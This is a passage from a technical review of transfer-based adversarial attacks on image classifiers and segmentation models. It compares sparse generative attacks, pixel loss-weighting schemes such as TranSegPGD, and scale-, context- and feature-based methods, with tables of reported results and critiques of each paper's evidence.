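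With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and no cap on the colour change, TSAA fooled ResNet-50 on 63.76% of images by changing 0.46% of the pixels. GreedyFool changed 0.67% of the pixels and fooled it on 15.09%. However, when Ming and colleagues tested the same kind of TSAA attack, it fooled VGG-16 on 85.94% of images and the surrogate on only 61.24%. VGG-16 may be easy to fool with scattered extreme pixels, wherever they are. Changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels by similar amounts would test this.

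EGS-TSSA, a 2024 attack by Ming and colleagues, restricts where the generator can change the image. It computes a heat map from the surrogate, much like Grad-CAM's, and divides it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels for ResNet-50 or 13 by 13 for Inception-v3. It ranks the blocks by the Euclidean norm of their heat-map values and keeps the top 60%. As printed, the formula ignores the sign of those values, so a block with strong evidence against the right class ranks as high as one with equally strong evidence for it.

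Training EGS-TSSA takes two stages because a strong sparsity penalty at the start quickly empties the mask. The first stage has no penalty on the number of pixels and only mild guidance from the heat map. The second adds the penalty and strengthens the guidance.

With a cap of 10/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, EGS-TSSA raised the average transfer success rate on three other CNNs to 39.10%, from 33.29% for TSAA, with both attacks changing 10.52% of the pixels. Success rose from 39.48% to 57.66% on VGG-16 but fell from 51.18% to 44.86% on DenseNet-161. EGS-TSSA also degraded segmentation and object-detection models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TSAA had put many of its changes in regions that the heat map ranks as unimportant, and EGS-TSSA's restriction almost reversed that pattern.

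GPG, introduced in 2026, guides how pixels change colour without restricting which pixels change. According to *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, by Dongsu Song and Jay Hoon Jung, its training encourages these colour changes to resemble perturbations that PGD produces for each class.

### Adjusting the sparsity coefficient during training

Nobody knows in advance what density a given coefficient will produce, and the relationship changes as the generator learns. Researchers have therefore had to train, measure the density, and try again with another coefficient. Song and Jung automate this in their method, Density Feedback Control. After each epoch (a full pass through the training images), it measures the mean density $\rho_t$, compares it with the target $\rho^*$, and updates the coefficient:

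$$e_t = \frac{\rho_t - \rho^*}{\rho^*}, \qquad v_{t+1} = (1-c)\,v_t + \gamma e_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max(0,\ \lambda_t + v_{t+1}).$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustments, and $c$ controls how quickly earlier adjustments decay. The generator and the rest of its loss stay the same.

Suppose the target is 10%, $c$ is 0.5, and both $\gamma$ and the initial coefficient are 0.0001. If the first measured density is 30%, the error is 2 and the coefficient rises to 0.0003. If the density then drops to 5%, the error is −0.5, but half of the previous adjustment carries over, so the coefficient rises again, to 0.00035, even though the mask is already too sparse. If the density stays at 5% for another epoch, the coefficient falls to 0.000325.

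GPG's training followed this pattern. With $c$ at 0.5, its density dropped to about 4%, recovered as the coefficient fell, and finished at 10.8%. With $c$ at 1, which removes the carry-over, the density stayed within a percentage point of the target from the eighth epoch on. The two runs ended with almost the same average transfer, 27.76% and 27.72%, so the temporary drop in density doesn't seem to be why the method works.

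### Transfer with a tenth of the pixels

Song and Jung used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and five other CNNs and five transformers as targets. They limited the change to each colour value to 10/255 and aimed to change 10% of the pixels, or about 5,000 per image. They counted only images that the target had originally classified correctly. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Mean density | Surrogate | CNN targets | Transformer targets |
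|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 12.90 | 100.00 | 13.67 | 4.58 |
| GreedyFool | 12.72 | 100.00 | 15.60 | 5.91 |
| Sparse PGD, better version | 9.99 | 99.95 | 20.27 | 6.93 |
| TSAA | 10.86 | 75.41 | 25.23 | 7.48 |
| TSAA with feedback | 9.99 | 84.63 | 40.83 | 12.65 |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22 | 76.81 | 29.24 | 8.87 |
| EGS-TSSA with feedback | 10.89 | 87.54 | 29.54 | 8.47 |
| GPG | 11.69 | 80.67 | 32.99 | 9.08 |
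| GPG with feedback | 10.82 | 83.12 | 42.09 | 13.45 |

The per-image attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time but transferred to other CNNs at most 20.27% of the time. The generators did worse on the surrogate and better on other CNNs, as expected from He and colleagues' overfitting argument. Feedback raised GPG by 9.1 points and TSAA by 15.6 while slightly reducing the number of changed pixels, so the improvement can't come from changing more pixels.

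But nearly all of the improvement on CNNs came from two targets, DenseNet-161 and Wide ResNet-50. Feedback raised GPG's success on them by 27.1 and 19.0 points. On the other three CNNs, GPG's average went from 24.8% to 24.6%, as losses on Inception-v3 and VGG-16 cancelled a gain on EfficientNet-B6. TSAA's average on those three rose by only 1.5 points. Wide ResNet-50 closely resembles the surrogate, so part of the gain may come from perturbations that are better suited to models like ResNet-50.

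Song and Jung's TSAA baseline may also have been weak on DenseNet-161. It fooled that model on 28.71% of images, whereas TSAA reached 51.18% in Ming and colleagues' earlier test with the same surrogate and cap and a similar density. Adding feedback raised Song and Jung's rate to 59.13%, which is about 30 points above their own baseline but about 8 points above the earlier result. The two studies may have counted different images, however.

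Transfer to transformers remained poor, with a best average success rate of 13.45%. Feedback raised GPG's success rate on the transformer TNT-Small from 10.49% to 23.58% but lowered it on Swin and Twins.

Attacks that change every pixel succeed much more often, but they have a far larger perturbation budget. Dai and colleagues ran one such attack, OPS, from ResNet-50 with a cap of 16/255, and its success rate averaged 96.1% across seven targets and the surrogate. A sparse attack that changes a tenth of the pixels by up to 10/255 can make at most one-sixteenth as much total change, so the comparison doesn't show that sparse attacks use their budget inefficiently.

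Song and Jung used only one surrogate, one target density and one dataset. Feedback might help less at 1% of pixels, where the generator can try few alternatives, or with a transformer as the surrogate. They also had to halve the initial coefficient for TSAA, because the value that worked for the other two attacks emptied its mask after the warm-up.

### Do the locations matter?

A generator keeps changing which pixels it selects, even when its density is steady. With a fixed coefficient, GPG dropped 31% to 44% of its selected pixels in each epoch that Song and Jung examined. With feedback, it dropped 35% to 66%.

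To test whether the dropped pixels were useful, they took the current perturbation and restored every pixel the generator had dropped since the previous epoch. For comparison, they added the same number of random unused pixels. Both versions used the generator's current colour changes. After the last epoch with a fixed coefficient, the average success rate across the ten targets was 21.03%. Restoring the dropped pixels raised it by 6.33 percentage points, while adding random pixels raised it by 0.90. With feedback, the starting rate was 27.76%. Restoring the dropped pixels raised it by 3.30 points, while adding random pixels lowered it by 0.49.

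This is good evidence that, given the changes the generator proposes, some pixels are more useful to perturb than others. Song and Jung also infer that a fixed coefficient makes the generator discard more effective pixels, which would explain why feedback helps. The difference between restored and random pixels was larger with the fixed coefficient in every epoch they compared.

The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of location, though. Where the mask is zero, the proposed colour change has no effect on the perturbation, so training does little to improve it. The generator had used the restored pixels only one epoch earlier, so their colour changes were probably still well suited to the attack. Many of the random pixels may never have had useful colour changes. A fairer test would optimise the colour changes separately for each set of pixels.

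Unlike TSAA, EGS-TSSA confines its changes to the regions that the surrogate's features mark as important. Without feedback, this restriction raised success on CNNs from 25.23% to 29.24%, but with feedback it lowered success from 40.83% to 29.54%.

To find out why, Song and Jung tested EGS-TSSA's proposed perturbations, including recently dropped pixels, before and after applying the restriction. Without the restriction, the fixed coefficient averaged 22.44% success over eight epochs and feedback averaged 25.36%. With it, the rates fell to 17.19% and 16.74%. Feedback's extra benefit therefore depended on pixels outside the regions that the surrogate ranked as important. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that gradients from outside a surrogate's focus regions can improve transfer. However, some of the loss must come from having fewer pixels, and the study has no control that removes an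 equal number at random.

### Average density and a limit on every image

The densities in the main results are averages, so Song and Jung also applied a limit to each image. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the target and changed no more than a set share of that image's pixels. The table gives the average success rate across all ten targets, in percent.

| Attack | No limit per image | At most 10% | At most 12% |
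|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse PGD, better version | 13.60 | 13.60 | 14.81 |
| GPG | 21.03 | 7.95 | 13.51 |
| GPG with feedback | 27.76 | 13.74 | 19.63 |
| TSAA | 16.36 | 6.41 | 11.41 |
| TSAA with feedback | 26.74 | 15.72 | 22.19 |
| EGS-TSSA | 19.06 | 9.48 | 13.43 |

GPG's success rate was more than 7 percentage points higher than sparse PGD's when only the average share of pixels changed mattered. But when each perturbation could change at most 10% of an image's pixels, GPG succeeded on 7.95% of images and sparse PGD on 13.60%. More than 60% of the perturbations from GPG and TSAA exceeded this limit and counted as failures. Sparse PGD always stays within its limit, and the researchers ran it again for each limit.

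With feedback, GPG matched sparse PGD at the 10% limit, and TSAA beat it by about 2 points. Song and Jung estimate that 2.60 points of GPG's 5.78-point gain and 3.79 of TSAA's 9.31 came from keeping more images within the limit, and that the rest came from fooling target models more often on the same images. On images where GPG met the limit both with and without feedback, feedback raised its success rate from 26.64% to 35.52%.

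The same calculation weakens the case for restricting EGS-TSSA to important regions. At the 10% limit and without feedback, the restriction raised TSAA's success by 3.07 points, but 2.14 of those came from keeping more images within the limit and only about 0.9 from better success on the same images. With feedback, the restriction lowered success by 6.76 points, of which 5.20 came from fooling targets less often.

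Because every image over the limit counts as a failure, GPG's 7.95% may understate what its perturbations can do under a strict limit. The generator scores each pixel before rounding, so an attacker could keep only the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image. Some attacks would stop working, but the rest would now count as successes. Song and Jung suggest adjusting the coefficient according to the densest perturbations instead of the average, which would train the generator to stay within the limit.

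## Weighting the pixels that a segmentation model labels

A sparse attack has to choose which image pixels to change. An attack on a segmentation model can change all of them, but it has to decide how much weight to give each labelled pixel's error in the loss. Researchers first used such weights to strengthen white-box attacks and later tried them to improve transfer.

### Why misread pixels dominate the gradient

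The usual error at a labelled pixel is the cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives the right class. Its derivative with respect to the model's score $u_k$ for class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y,\\ p_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) point out in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that the gradient grows as $p_y$ falls, so the pixels that the model misclassifies most badly have the most influence. With two classes, if the right class has a probability of 0.9 at one pixel and 0.05 at another, the derivatives are 0.1 and 0.95 in size. With equal weights and all else the same, the second pixel has 9.5 times as much influence as the first. But the model already misclassifies the second pixel, so raising the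 error there further gains nothing on that model.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, found that misread pixels dominated the loss during ordinary PGD attacks. Their attack splits the $N$ labelled pixels into those the model still labels correctly, $P_T$, and those it misreads, $P_F$, and weights the two groups differently:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{j\in P_T}\ell_j + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j\in P_F}\ell_j, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

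Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. At the first step, $\lambda$ is zero and only correctly labelled pixels count. By the last step it is just under one half, so the weights are nearly equal. At step 11 of 20, correctly labelled pixels have three times the weight of misread ones. In the example above, this weighting would reduce the imbalance, but the misread pixel would still have about three times as much influence as the other.

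Ignoring pixels the model already mislabelled throughout the attack worked less well, because later steps could restore their correct labels. Croce and colleagues had more success with this approach. On one robust model, with a perturbation cap of 12/255 and 300 iterations, an attack that ignored these pixels left 31.5% of all pixels correctly labelled, compared with 45.3% for SegPGD. They also changed the optimiser, which may be why the approach worked for them.

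Other attacks weight pixels differently. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) weights each pixel by the cosine similarity between the model's class probabilities and the correct label, so the weight falls smoothly as the prediction gets worse. In the example, the weight would be 0.99 for the correctly labelled pixel and 0.05 for the mislabelled one. If the attack treats these weights as constants, the correctly labelled pixel has about twice the influence of the mislabelled one. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) gives more weight to pixels where the model is uncertain, since their labels should be easier to change, and ignores pixels that the model mislabels with at least 75% confidence.

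Croce and colleagues also tried weighting pixels by the rarity of their class, because mIoU counts every class equally. On a robust model, with perturbations capped at 8/255, this lowered mIoU from 40.6 to 38.4, even though the share of correctly labelled pixels rose from 74.0% to 77.4%.

These were mainly white-box attacks, but Gu and colleagues ran a small transfer test on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. They computed perturbations on an adversarially trained PSPNet and tested them on three adversarially trained versions of DeepLabV3, another segmentation CNN. The targets' mIoU was between 14.9 and 16.9 under PGD and between 11.9 and 13.4 under SegPGD. SegPGD's advantage of about three points may not carry over to models trained without adversarial examples.

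### The two stages of TranSegPGD

Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, designed their weights specifically for transfer. The first stage uses SegPGD's split, with a weight $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$:

$$L_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{N}\sum_{i\in P_T}\ell_i + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i\in P_F}\ell_i.$$

Once the surrogate misreads every pixel, this split no longer distinguishes between them. The second stage therefore ranks pixels by how far the surrogate's output has moved from its output on the clean image. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of class probabilities at pixel $i$:

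$$D_i = \sum_c p^{adv}_{i,c}\,\log\frac{p^{adv}_{i,c}}{p^{clean}_{i,c}}.$$

Pixels whose divergence is above the image's average form the group $P_H$, which Jia and colleagues call high-transferability pixels. The rest form $P_L$. The second loss is

$$L_2 = \frac{1-\beta}{N}\sum_{i\in P_H}\ell_i + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i\in P_L}\ell_i,$$

where a $\beta$ below one half favours the first group.

The invented example below has four labelled pixels and sets $\beta$ to 0.2. Pixel 3 exactly equals the average divergence of 1.0, so only pixel 4 gets the high weight. The last two columns show what each pixel contributes to the gradient at one image value.

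| Labelled pixel | Divergence | Weight | Contribution before weighting | Contribution after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +1 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +1 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +1 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Total | | | +1 | −1.0 |

The image value goes up with equal weights but down with the second-stage weights. The decrease raises the error at pixel 4 and lowers it at the other three.

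Because the threshold is an average, a pixel's weight also depends on the rest of the image. If pixel 3 had a divergence of 1.5, the average would be 1.125 and pixel 3 would get the high weight too. If pixel 4's divergence then rose from 2.4 to 6.4, the average would rise to 2.125 and pixel 3 would lose its high weight, although its own output hadn't changed.

It's unclear when the attack switches stages. According to the text, the second stage handles the case where the surrogate misclassifies every pixel. But the printed algorithm uses the second loss only when the surrogate misclassifies no pixels, and the first loss otherwise. Since segmentation models misclassify some pixels in almost every clean image, an attack that followed the printed algorithm would hardly ever use the second loss.

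The condition was probably meant to check for correctly labelled pixels instead. Even then, a single correct pixel would delay the second stage, and the full attack still leaves the surrogate with a small positive mIoU after 20 steps, so some images might never reach that stage. The experiments may have used a looser rule, and the results could depend on that rule. Jia and colleagues also list a dynamic step size among their contributions, but they don't describe one, and their stated settings fix the step at 2/255.

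### Transfer on photographs and street scenes

Jia and colleagues tested TranSegPGD on PASCAL VOC with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 20 steps. The surrogates and targets were PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each with ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 as its backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. PSPNet-Res101 had an mIoU of 79.11 on clean images. Perturbations computed on PSPNet-Res50 lowered it to 36.91 with PGD, 36.76 with SegPGD and 34.57 with TranSegPGD.

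Across the eight surrogate-target pairs with different backbones, the average mIoU was 33.3 after PGD, 32.6 after SegPGD and 31.1 after TranSegPGD. TranSegPGD gave the lowest mIoU on every pair, 1.3 to 3.3 points below PGD. When the surrogate and target shared a backbone, PGD alone reduced mIoU to 5.4 or less, so there was little room to improve.

Momentum made a larger difference than the weights. When adversarial examples were transferred from PSPNet-Res50 to PSPNet-Res101, the momentum attack without weights reduced mIoU to 29.71, nearly five points lower than TranSegPGD did. Adding the weights lowered it further. The table gives mIoU on PASCAL VOC for five targets, with PSPNet-Res50 as the surrogate. SegFormer and Segmenter are transformers, and FCN is an older CNN.

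| Target | Clean images | Momentum | Momentum with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet-Res101 | 79.11 | 29.71 | 26.42 |
| DeepLabV3-Res101 | 80.55 | 32.63 | 28.61 |
| FCN | 69.10 | 36.88 | 34.62 |
| SegFormer | 77.19 | 43.61 | 42.60 |
| Segmenter | 78.50 | 54.53 | 53.76 |

The pixel weights gained three to four points on the two targets most like the surrogate but only about one point on the transformers. They still helped when the base attack used momentum, whereas the gains from AdaEA's weights and filter mostly shrank. But when Jia and colleagues added the pixel weights to an attack that blurs the gradient, the gain on PSPNet-Res101 was only 0.4 points.

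The pattern was similar on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes. Adding the weights to momentum lowered mIoU from 16.64 to 13.20 on PSPNet-Res101 and from 45.86 to 43.95 on SegFormer. On BiSeNet, a CNN whose design differs from the surrogate's, mIoU fell from 41.39 to 37.85. The weights can therefore help on targets that don't closely resemble the surrogate.

Jia and colleagues also tested the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model that outlines objects without naming them. They report in a chart that adding the weights to three attacks computed on PSPNet-Res50 lowered SAM's mIoU. The main paper doesn't explain how they prompted SAM or matched its outlines to the classes in PASCAL VOC, so this result is hard to compare with the others.

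### What each stage adds

The ablation used PSPNet-Res50 as the surrogate on PASCAL VOC and gives the mIoU left by each version of the attack.

| Version | Surrogate | PSPNet-Res101 | DeepLabV3-Res101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.60 | 36.91 | 38.59 |
| First stage only | 2.80 | 36.38 | 38.03 |
| Second stage only | 3.93 | 36.15 | 37.22 |
| Both stages | 1.55 | 34.57 | 36.74 |

As intended, the first stage has more effect on the surrogate, and the second on the targets. But the second stage alone gained only 0.76 points on PSPNet-Res101 and 1.37 on DeepLabV3-Res101. Because the attack starts from random noise, repeated runs would help show whether such small differences are reliable.

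On PSPNet-Res101, the two stages together gained 2.34 points, more than the 1.29-point sum of their separate gains. On DeepLabV3-Res101, the combined gain was slightly less than the sum. The first stage should be the same as SegPGD, but it left 2.80 on the surrogate in the ablation, while SegPGD left 2.09 in the main results. One possible reason is that the ablation used a fixed $\gamma$ instead of SegPGD's schedule.

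### How loss weights fare in other groups' tests

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran these attacks in *SegTrans* in 12 transfer settings, again with a cap of 8/255. On average, PGD lowered the target's mIoU by 29.8 points, SegPGD by 31.5, TranSegPGD by 32.4 and CosPGD by 32.8. TranSegPGD beat SegPGD in nine settings but did worse than plain PGD in two. CosPGD did slightly better than TranSegPGD on average, even though it was designed as a white-box attack.

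Momentum lowered mIoU by 41.8 points in the same test, but it also changed the images more. The image-similarity scores for PASCAL VOC imply a typical change of about 6.3 brightness levels out of 255 for momentum and 3.3 for TranSegPGD. Both were within the cap of 8, but momentum used more of it, which may partly explain its better result. TranSegPGD's changes were about the same size as PGD's, so its smaller gain must come from the direction or placement of the changes.

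*PB-UAP* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, used the attacks to make a single perturbation for many images. TranSegPGD did better than SegPGD on four of six models and worse on the other two.

*FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) reports results less favourable to loss weights. It also uses PSPNet-Res50 as the surrogate and PSPNet-Res101 as the target on PASCAL VOC, with a cap of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255.

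| Attack | mIoU on the surrogate | mIoU on the target |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.72 | 54.73 |
| SegPGD | 5.41 | 54.10 |
| CosPGD | 1.84 | 56.63 |
| NI-FGSM, a momentum attack | 7.71 | 33.49 |

CosPGD was much stronger than PGD on the surrogate but transferred less well, which looks like the overfitting seen in classifiers. Park and colleagues didn't test TranSegPGD, and their PGD result of 54.73 is almost 18 points above the 36.91 that Jia and colleagues report for the same pair of architectures and nominally the same attack settings. Differences in training or image processing may explain this gap. Because the gap is far larger than any gain from the weights, attacks on segmentation models should be compared only within one experiment.

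The number of steps could explain why the studies disagree about CosPGD. In *GenSeg* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), five-step CosPGD lowered mIoU on unseen models by an average of 23.8 points, and five-step SegPGD lowered it by 22.8. CosPGD was also ahead in the test by Song and colleagues, which appears to have used ten steps, but it fell behind with 20. Perhaps focusing on correctly labelled pixels helps transfer early in an attack but later fits the perturbation to the surrogate. The models also differed between studies, so testing this would require varying only the number of steps.

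### Is divergence a good stand-in for transferability?

TranSegPGD identifies highly transferable pixels by the KL divergence between one surrogate's outputs before and after the attack. This divergence can't show whether another model's output at the same pixel has changed, or changed in the same direction. An agreement filter at least compares several surrogates.

Jia and colleagues base the measure on earlier work with classifiers, which suggests that adversarial images transfer better when they lie further from the distribution of clean images. They treat each labelled pixel as a separate image, although the labelled pixels all belong to one perturbed image. The KL divergence also measures how much the surrogate's output changes, not how far the input lies from clean images. The output can change a lot because of a weakness that only the surrogate has.

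The divergence also depends strongly on the surrogate's initial confidence. In a two-class model, if the attack reduces a pixel's probability of the right class from 0.99 to 0.10, the divergence is about 3.8. If another pixel's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.10, the divergence is only 0.8. Both pixels now have the same prediction and cross-entropy error, but the first is much more likely to get the high weight. This would make sense if attacking pixels that the surrogate initially labeled with confidence improved transfer, but the ablation doesn't test that.

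The second stage also restores some of the imbalance that the first stage reduces. The pixels whose outputs have moved furthest will often be badly misclassified ones, which already have large gradients. Raising their errors further doesn't help on the surrogate, but it could help on a target that needs a stronger push to misclassify them. This is probably the best argument for the second stage. If the target already misclassifies those pixels, the extra weight doesn't help there either.

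GenSeg favours the opposite pixels. It trains a generator to make perturbations, using a ResNet-50 to extract features from the clean and perturbed images. At each position $j$, it compares the clean features $F_j$ with the perturbed features $F'_j$, and it trains the generator to lower

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j W_j\big(1 - D_{JS}(F'_j, F_j)\big), \qquad W_j = \frac{F_j\cdot F'_j}{\lVert F_j\rVert\,\lVert F'_j\rVert}.$$

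$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of the KL divergence. The weight $W_j$ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, so it is highest where the perturbation has changed them least. A position with a cosine of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with 0.1.

In Zhang and colleagues' ablation on Cityscapes, these weights increased the drop in PSPNet's mIoU from 43.5 points to 55.4. This gain is much larger than that from TranSegPGD's second stage, though the attacks are too different to compare directly. The weights also helped on two related tasks that separate individual objects. If training differentiates through $W_j$, the generator can also lower the loss by reducing the cosine itself. This gives it a second way to push the features apart, so part of the gain may not come from choosing positions.

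The two methods may be compatible. GenSeg's weights resemble TranSegPGD's first stage, since both concentrate on places where the attack has had little effect so far. It may be best to spread the damage first and deepen it afterwards. But GenSeg's result weakens the case for favouring pixels solely because their output has changed a lot.

A direct test would pause the attack at the start of the second stage and record each labelled pixel's divergence on the surrogate. It would then run the perturbed image through several unseen models and count how many mislabel each pixel, excluding models that also mislabel it in the clean image. If divergence is a good proxy for transferability, more models should mislabel the pixels with higher divergence, even among pixels where the surrogate had similar confidence at the start.

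That would show whether divergence predicts transfer, but not whether the pixels with the most divergence should get more weight, since the unseen models might already mislabel them. The researchers would also need to continue the attack from the same point three times, giving the high weight to the pixels with the most divergence, to those with the least, and to a random set of the same size. If weighting the random set lowered the unseen models' mIoU as much as weighting the pixels with the most divergence, the second stage's gain would have to come from something other than divergence, such as the variety that uneven weights add to the gradient.

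## What else limits transfer to segmentation models

Adding TranSegPGD's loss weights to an attack usually lowered mIoU on unseen models by at most about four points more than the same attack without them. Unless much better weights exist, poor weighting can explain only a small part of why attacks on segmentation models transfer badly. Other groups blame the scales at which models recognise objects, the context around each object, or computing gradients from output labels.

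He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, reimplemented several attacks and ran them under the same conditions, with a cap of 8/255 and ten steps. They used three CNNs trained on PASCAL VOC and three trained on Cityscapes. The table averages results over the 12 pairs with different surrogate and target models. The targets' mIoU averaged about 74 on clean images. The last column gives the root-mean-square change to a colour value, out of 255, calculated from the image-similarity scores.

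| Attack | mIoU on unseen models | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| SegPGD | 48.6 | 2.6 |
| PGD | 39.4 | 2.8 |
| PGD with a blurred gradient | 35.9 | 2.9 |
| PGD with random resizing and padding | 30.3 | 2.7 |
| NI-FGSM, a momentum attack | 24.7 | 5.8 |
| Blurring, resizing and momentum together | 17.8 | 5.8 |

SegPGD, which gives more weight to correctly labelled pixels, did worse than PGD on all 12 pairs and on all six surrogates. The surrogate results contradict those originally reported for SegPGD, so the reimplementation may have weakened it. Random resizing lowered mIoU by nine points without making the perturbations larger. Momentum lowered mIoU further but roughly doubled the size of the perturbations.

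### Recognition at several scales

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, argue that something besides overfitting to the surrogate also limits transfer. They ran attacks for many steps and took it as a sign of overfitting when the targets' mIoU started to rise again. This happened after about five steps with PSPNet-Res50 as the surrogate, but hadn't happened after 10,000 with FCN8s-VGG16, an older CNN. Yet after 1,000 steps, the perturbation from FCN8s-VGG16 left PSPNet-Res101 with an mIoU of 40.32, so transfer was limited even without this kind of overfitting.

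This test only detects overfitting that gets worse as the attack continues. A perturbation could rely on the surrogate's peculiarities from the first step and still become more effective against other models with each step. The results therefore show that stopping early doesn't always improve transfer, but they don't rule out overfitting to the surrogate.

Gu and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the way segmentation models combine features at several scales to recognise objects of different sizes. Each model does this differently, so a perturbation that works at one scale may fail on a model that relies on another. At each step, their attack, dynamic scaling, resizes the image and its label map by the same random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 before computing the gradient. It doesn't select particular pixels or regions to perturb, so the perturbation can cover the whole image.

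Dynamic scaling improved transfer substantially. With PSPNet-Res50 as the surrogate, it lowered PSPNet-Res101's mIoU to 16.10, compared with 37.06 for the best attack at a fixed scale. With FCN8s-VGG16 as the surrogate, the target's mIoU fell from 40.32 to 20.38. TranSegPGD lowered PSPNet-Res101's mIoU only to 34.57 in the test by Jia and colleagues, with almost the same cap and the same mIoU on clean images. But TranSegPGD ran for 20 steps and dynamic scaling for 1,000, although Gu and colleagues report that dynamic scaling already transferred well after 200.

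The most direct evidence for the scale explanation comes from testing perturbations on the surrogate. A fixed-scale attack on FCN8s-VGG16 reduced its mIoU to 0.97 at full size. When the perturbed image was shrunk to half size, the same model scored 50.74, compared with 10.40 for an attack that used dynamic scaling. Differences between models can't explain this because the test used only one model. But shrinking an image also averages neighbouring pixels, which can erase the fine pattern of a perturbation. The fixed-scale attack may have failed at half size for that reason, and this averaging wouldn't happen when another model receives the image at its original size.

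Dynamic scaling may also help by varying the image. On surrogates with ResNet backbones, it stopped the targets' mIoU from rising as the attack continued, so it seems to reduce overfitting as well as dependence on scale. Comparing it with an attack that varies the image just as much without resizing would help separate these effects. Dynamic scaling helped little against two adversarially trained targets, where it lowered mIoU by less than two points more than the fixed-scale attack did.

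### Context that repairs mistakes

A segmentation model can use one object to identify another. If a perturbation makes a motorcycle hard to recognise, the model may still identify it from the person riding it. Song and colleagues argue that this context lets models avoid many of the errors a perturbation would otherwise cause. They designed their attack, SegTrans, to remove the context while computing the perturbation.

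SegTrans divides the image into 16 cells and keeps one randomly placed square, 32 pixels wide, in each. It blacks out everything else before computing the gradient, and it uses five such images in each iteration. This masks the input, but SegTrans does not select regions by how well they transfer. The squares in each masked image contain 16,384 pixels in total, less than a tenth of a typical PASCAL VOC photograph. Because the squares keep moving, the perturbation can eventually spread over most of the image.

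The main evidence for the context explanation is that attacks succeeded more often when Song and colleagues removed the background from images. This is consistent with the background helping models recover from an attack. But removing the background also makes an image unusual, and a model may label it less accurately even without an attack, so the difference may not come from lost context.

SegTrans has a second rationale. Heat maps showed that different models attended to different parts of the same image, and Song and colleagues argue that varying the visible regions stops the perturbation from depending on the parts the surrogate attends to most. This is close to the usual overfitting explanation. Random masks should reduce both problems, so we can't tell from SegTrans's success which matters more. We could find out by comparing the scattered squares with a single connected region of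 the same total area, which would leave more of the local context intact.

### Comparing internal features

Park and colleagues also believe that context protects segmentation models, but their attack, FSPGD, leaves the whole image visible. It replaces the loss on output labels with two measures of similarity between features in the middle of the surrogate. If $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are the clean and perturbed features at location $i$, these are

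$$L_{ex} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(f_i, f'_i), \qquad L_{in} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{(p,q)\in M}\cos(f'_p, f'_q).$$

Lowering $L_{ex}$ moves the features at every location away from their original values. $M$ contains the $K$ pairs of locations whose clean features have a cosine above 0.5, such as two wheels of a bicycle. Lowering $L_{in}$ makes the features in these pairs less alike, so that one wheel no longer helps the model recognise the other. At step $t$ of $T$, the attack tries to lower

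$$L = \frac{t}{T}L_{ex} + \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)L_{in}.$$

The printed algorithm adds the sign of this gradient to the image, which would make the features more similar. It presumably should subtract it.

FSPGD uses $L_{in}$ to choose pairs of locations in the feature map, but it doesn't choose which image pixels to change. $L_{in}$ is therefore more like a loss weight than a limit on the perturbation's support.

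The table shows what each part contributes, with PSPNet-Res50 as the surrogate on PASCAL VOC. PSPNet-Res101 scored 78.39 on clean images.

| Attack | mIoU on the surrogate | mIoU on PSPNet-Res101 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on output labels | 7.72 | 54.73 |
| Random resizing and padding | 6.41 | 32.00 |
| $L_{in}$ only | 4.06 | 60.96 |
| $L_{ex}$ only | 3.37 | 24.81 |
| Both, with the changing weights | 3.39 | 22.24 |

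Comparing clean and perturbed features accounts for nearly all of the improvement over PGD. Adding the context term improved the attack by only 2.57 points, and that gain depended on which pairs the term included. The target's mIoU was 28.49 when Park and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.87, and 43.03 when they lowered it to zero. Both settings made the attack weaker than leaving the context term out. They chose 0.5 because it gave the lowest average mIoU.

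The choice of layer mattered much more. Using a late layer of the surrogate reduced the surrogate's own mIoU to 1.92 but left the target's at 69.88, so the perturbation barely transferred. The middle layer that Park and colleagues chose reduced the surrogate's mIoU to 3.36 and the target's to 22.26. The late-layer perturbation seems to have overfit to the surrogate's later layers, which suggests that FSPGD works mainly because the two models share more of their middle features than their later ones. Both models have ResNet backbones, but the attack also transferred well to FCN with a VGG-16 backbone, reducing its mIoU from 59.80 to 19.81, which is some evidence that the shared features aren't specific to ResNets.

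### Comparison with TranSegPGD

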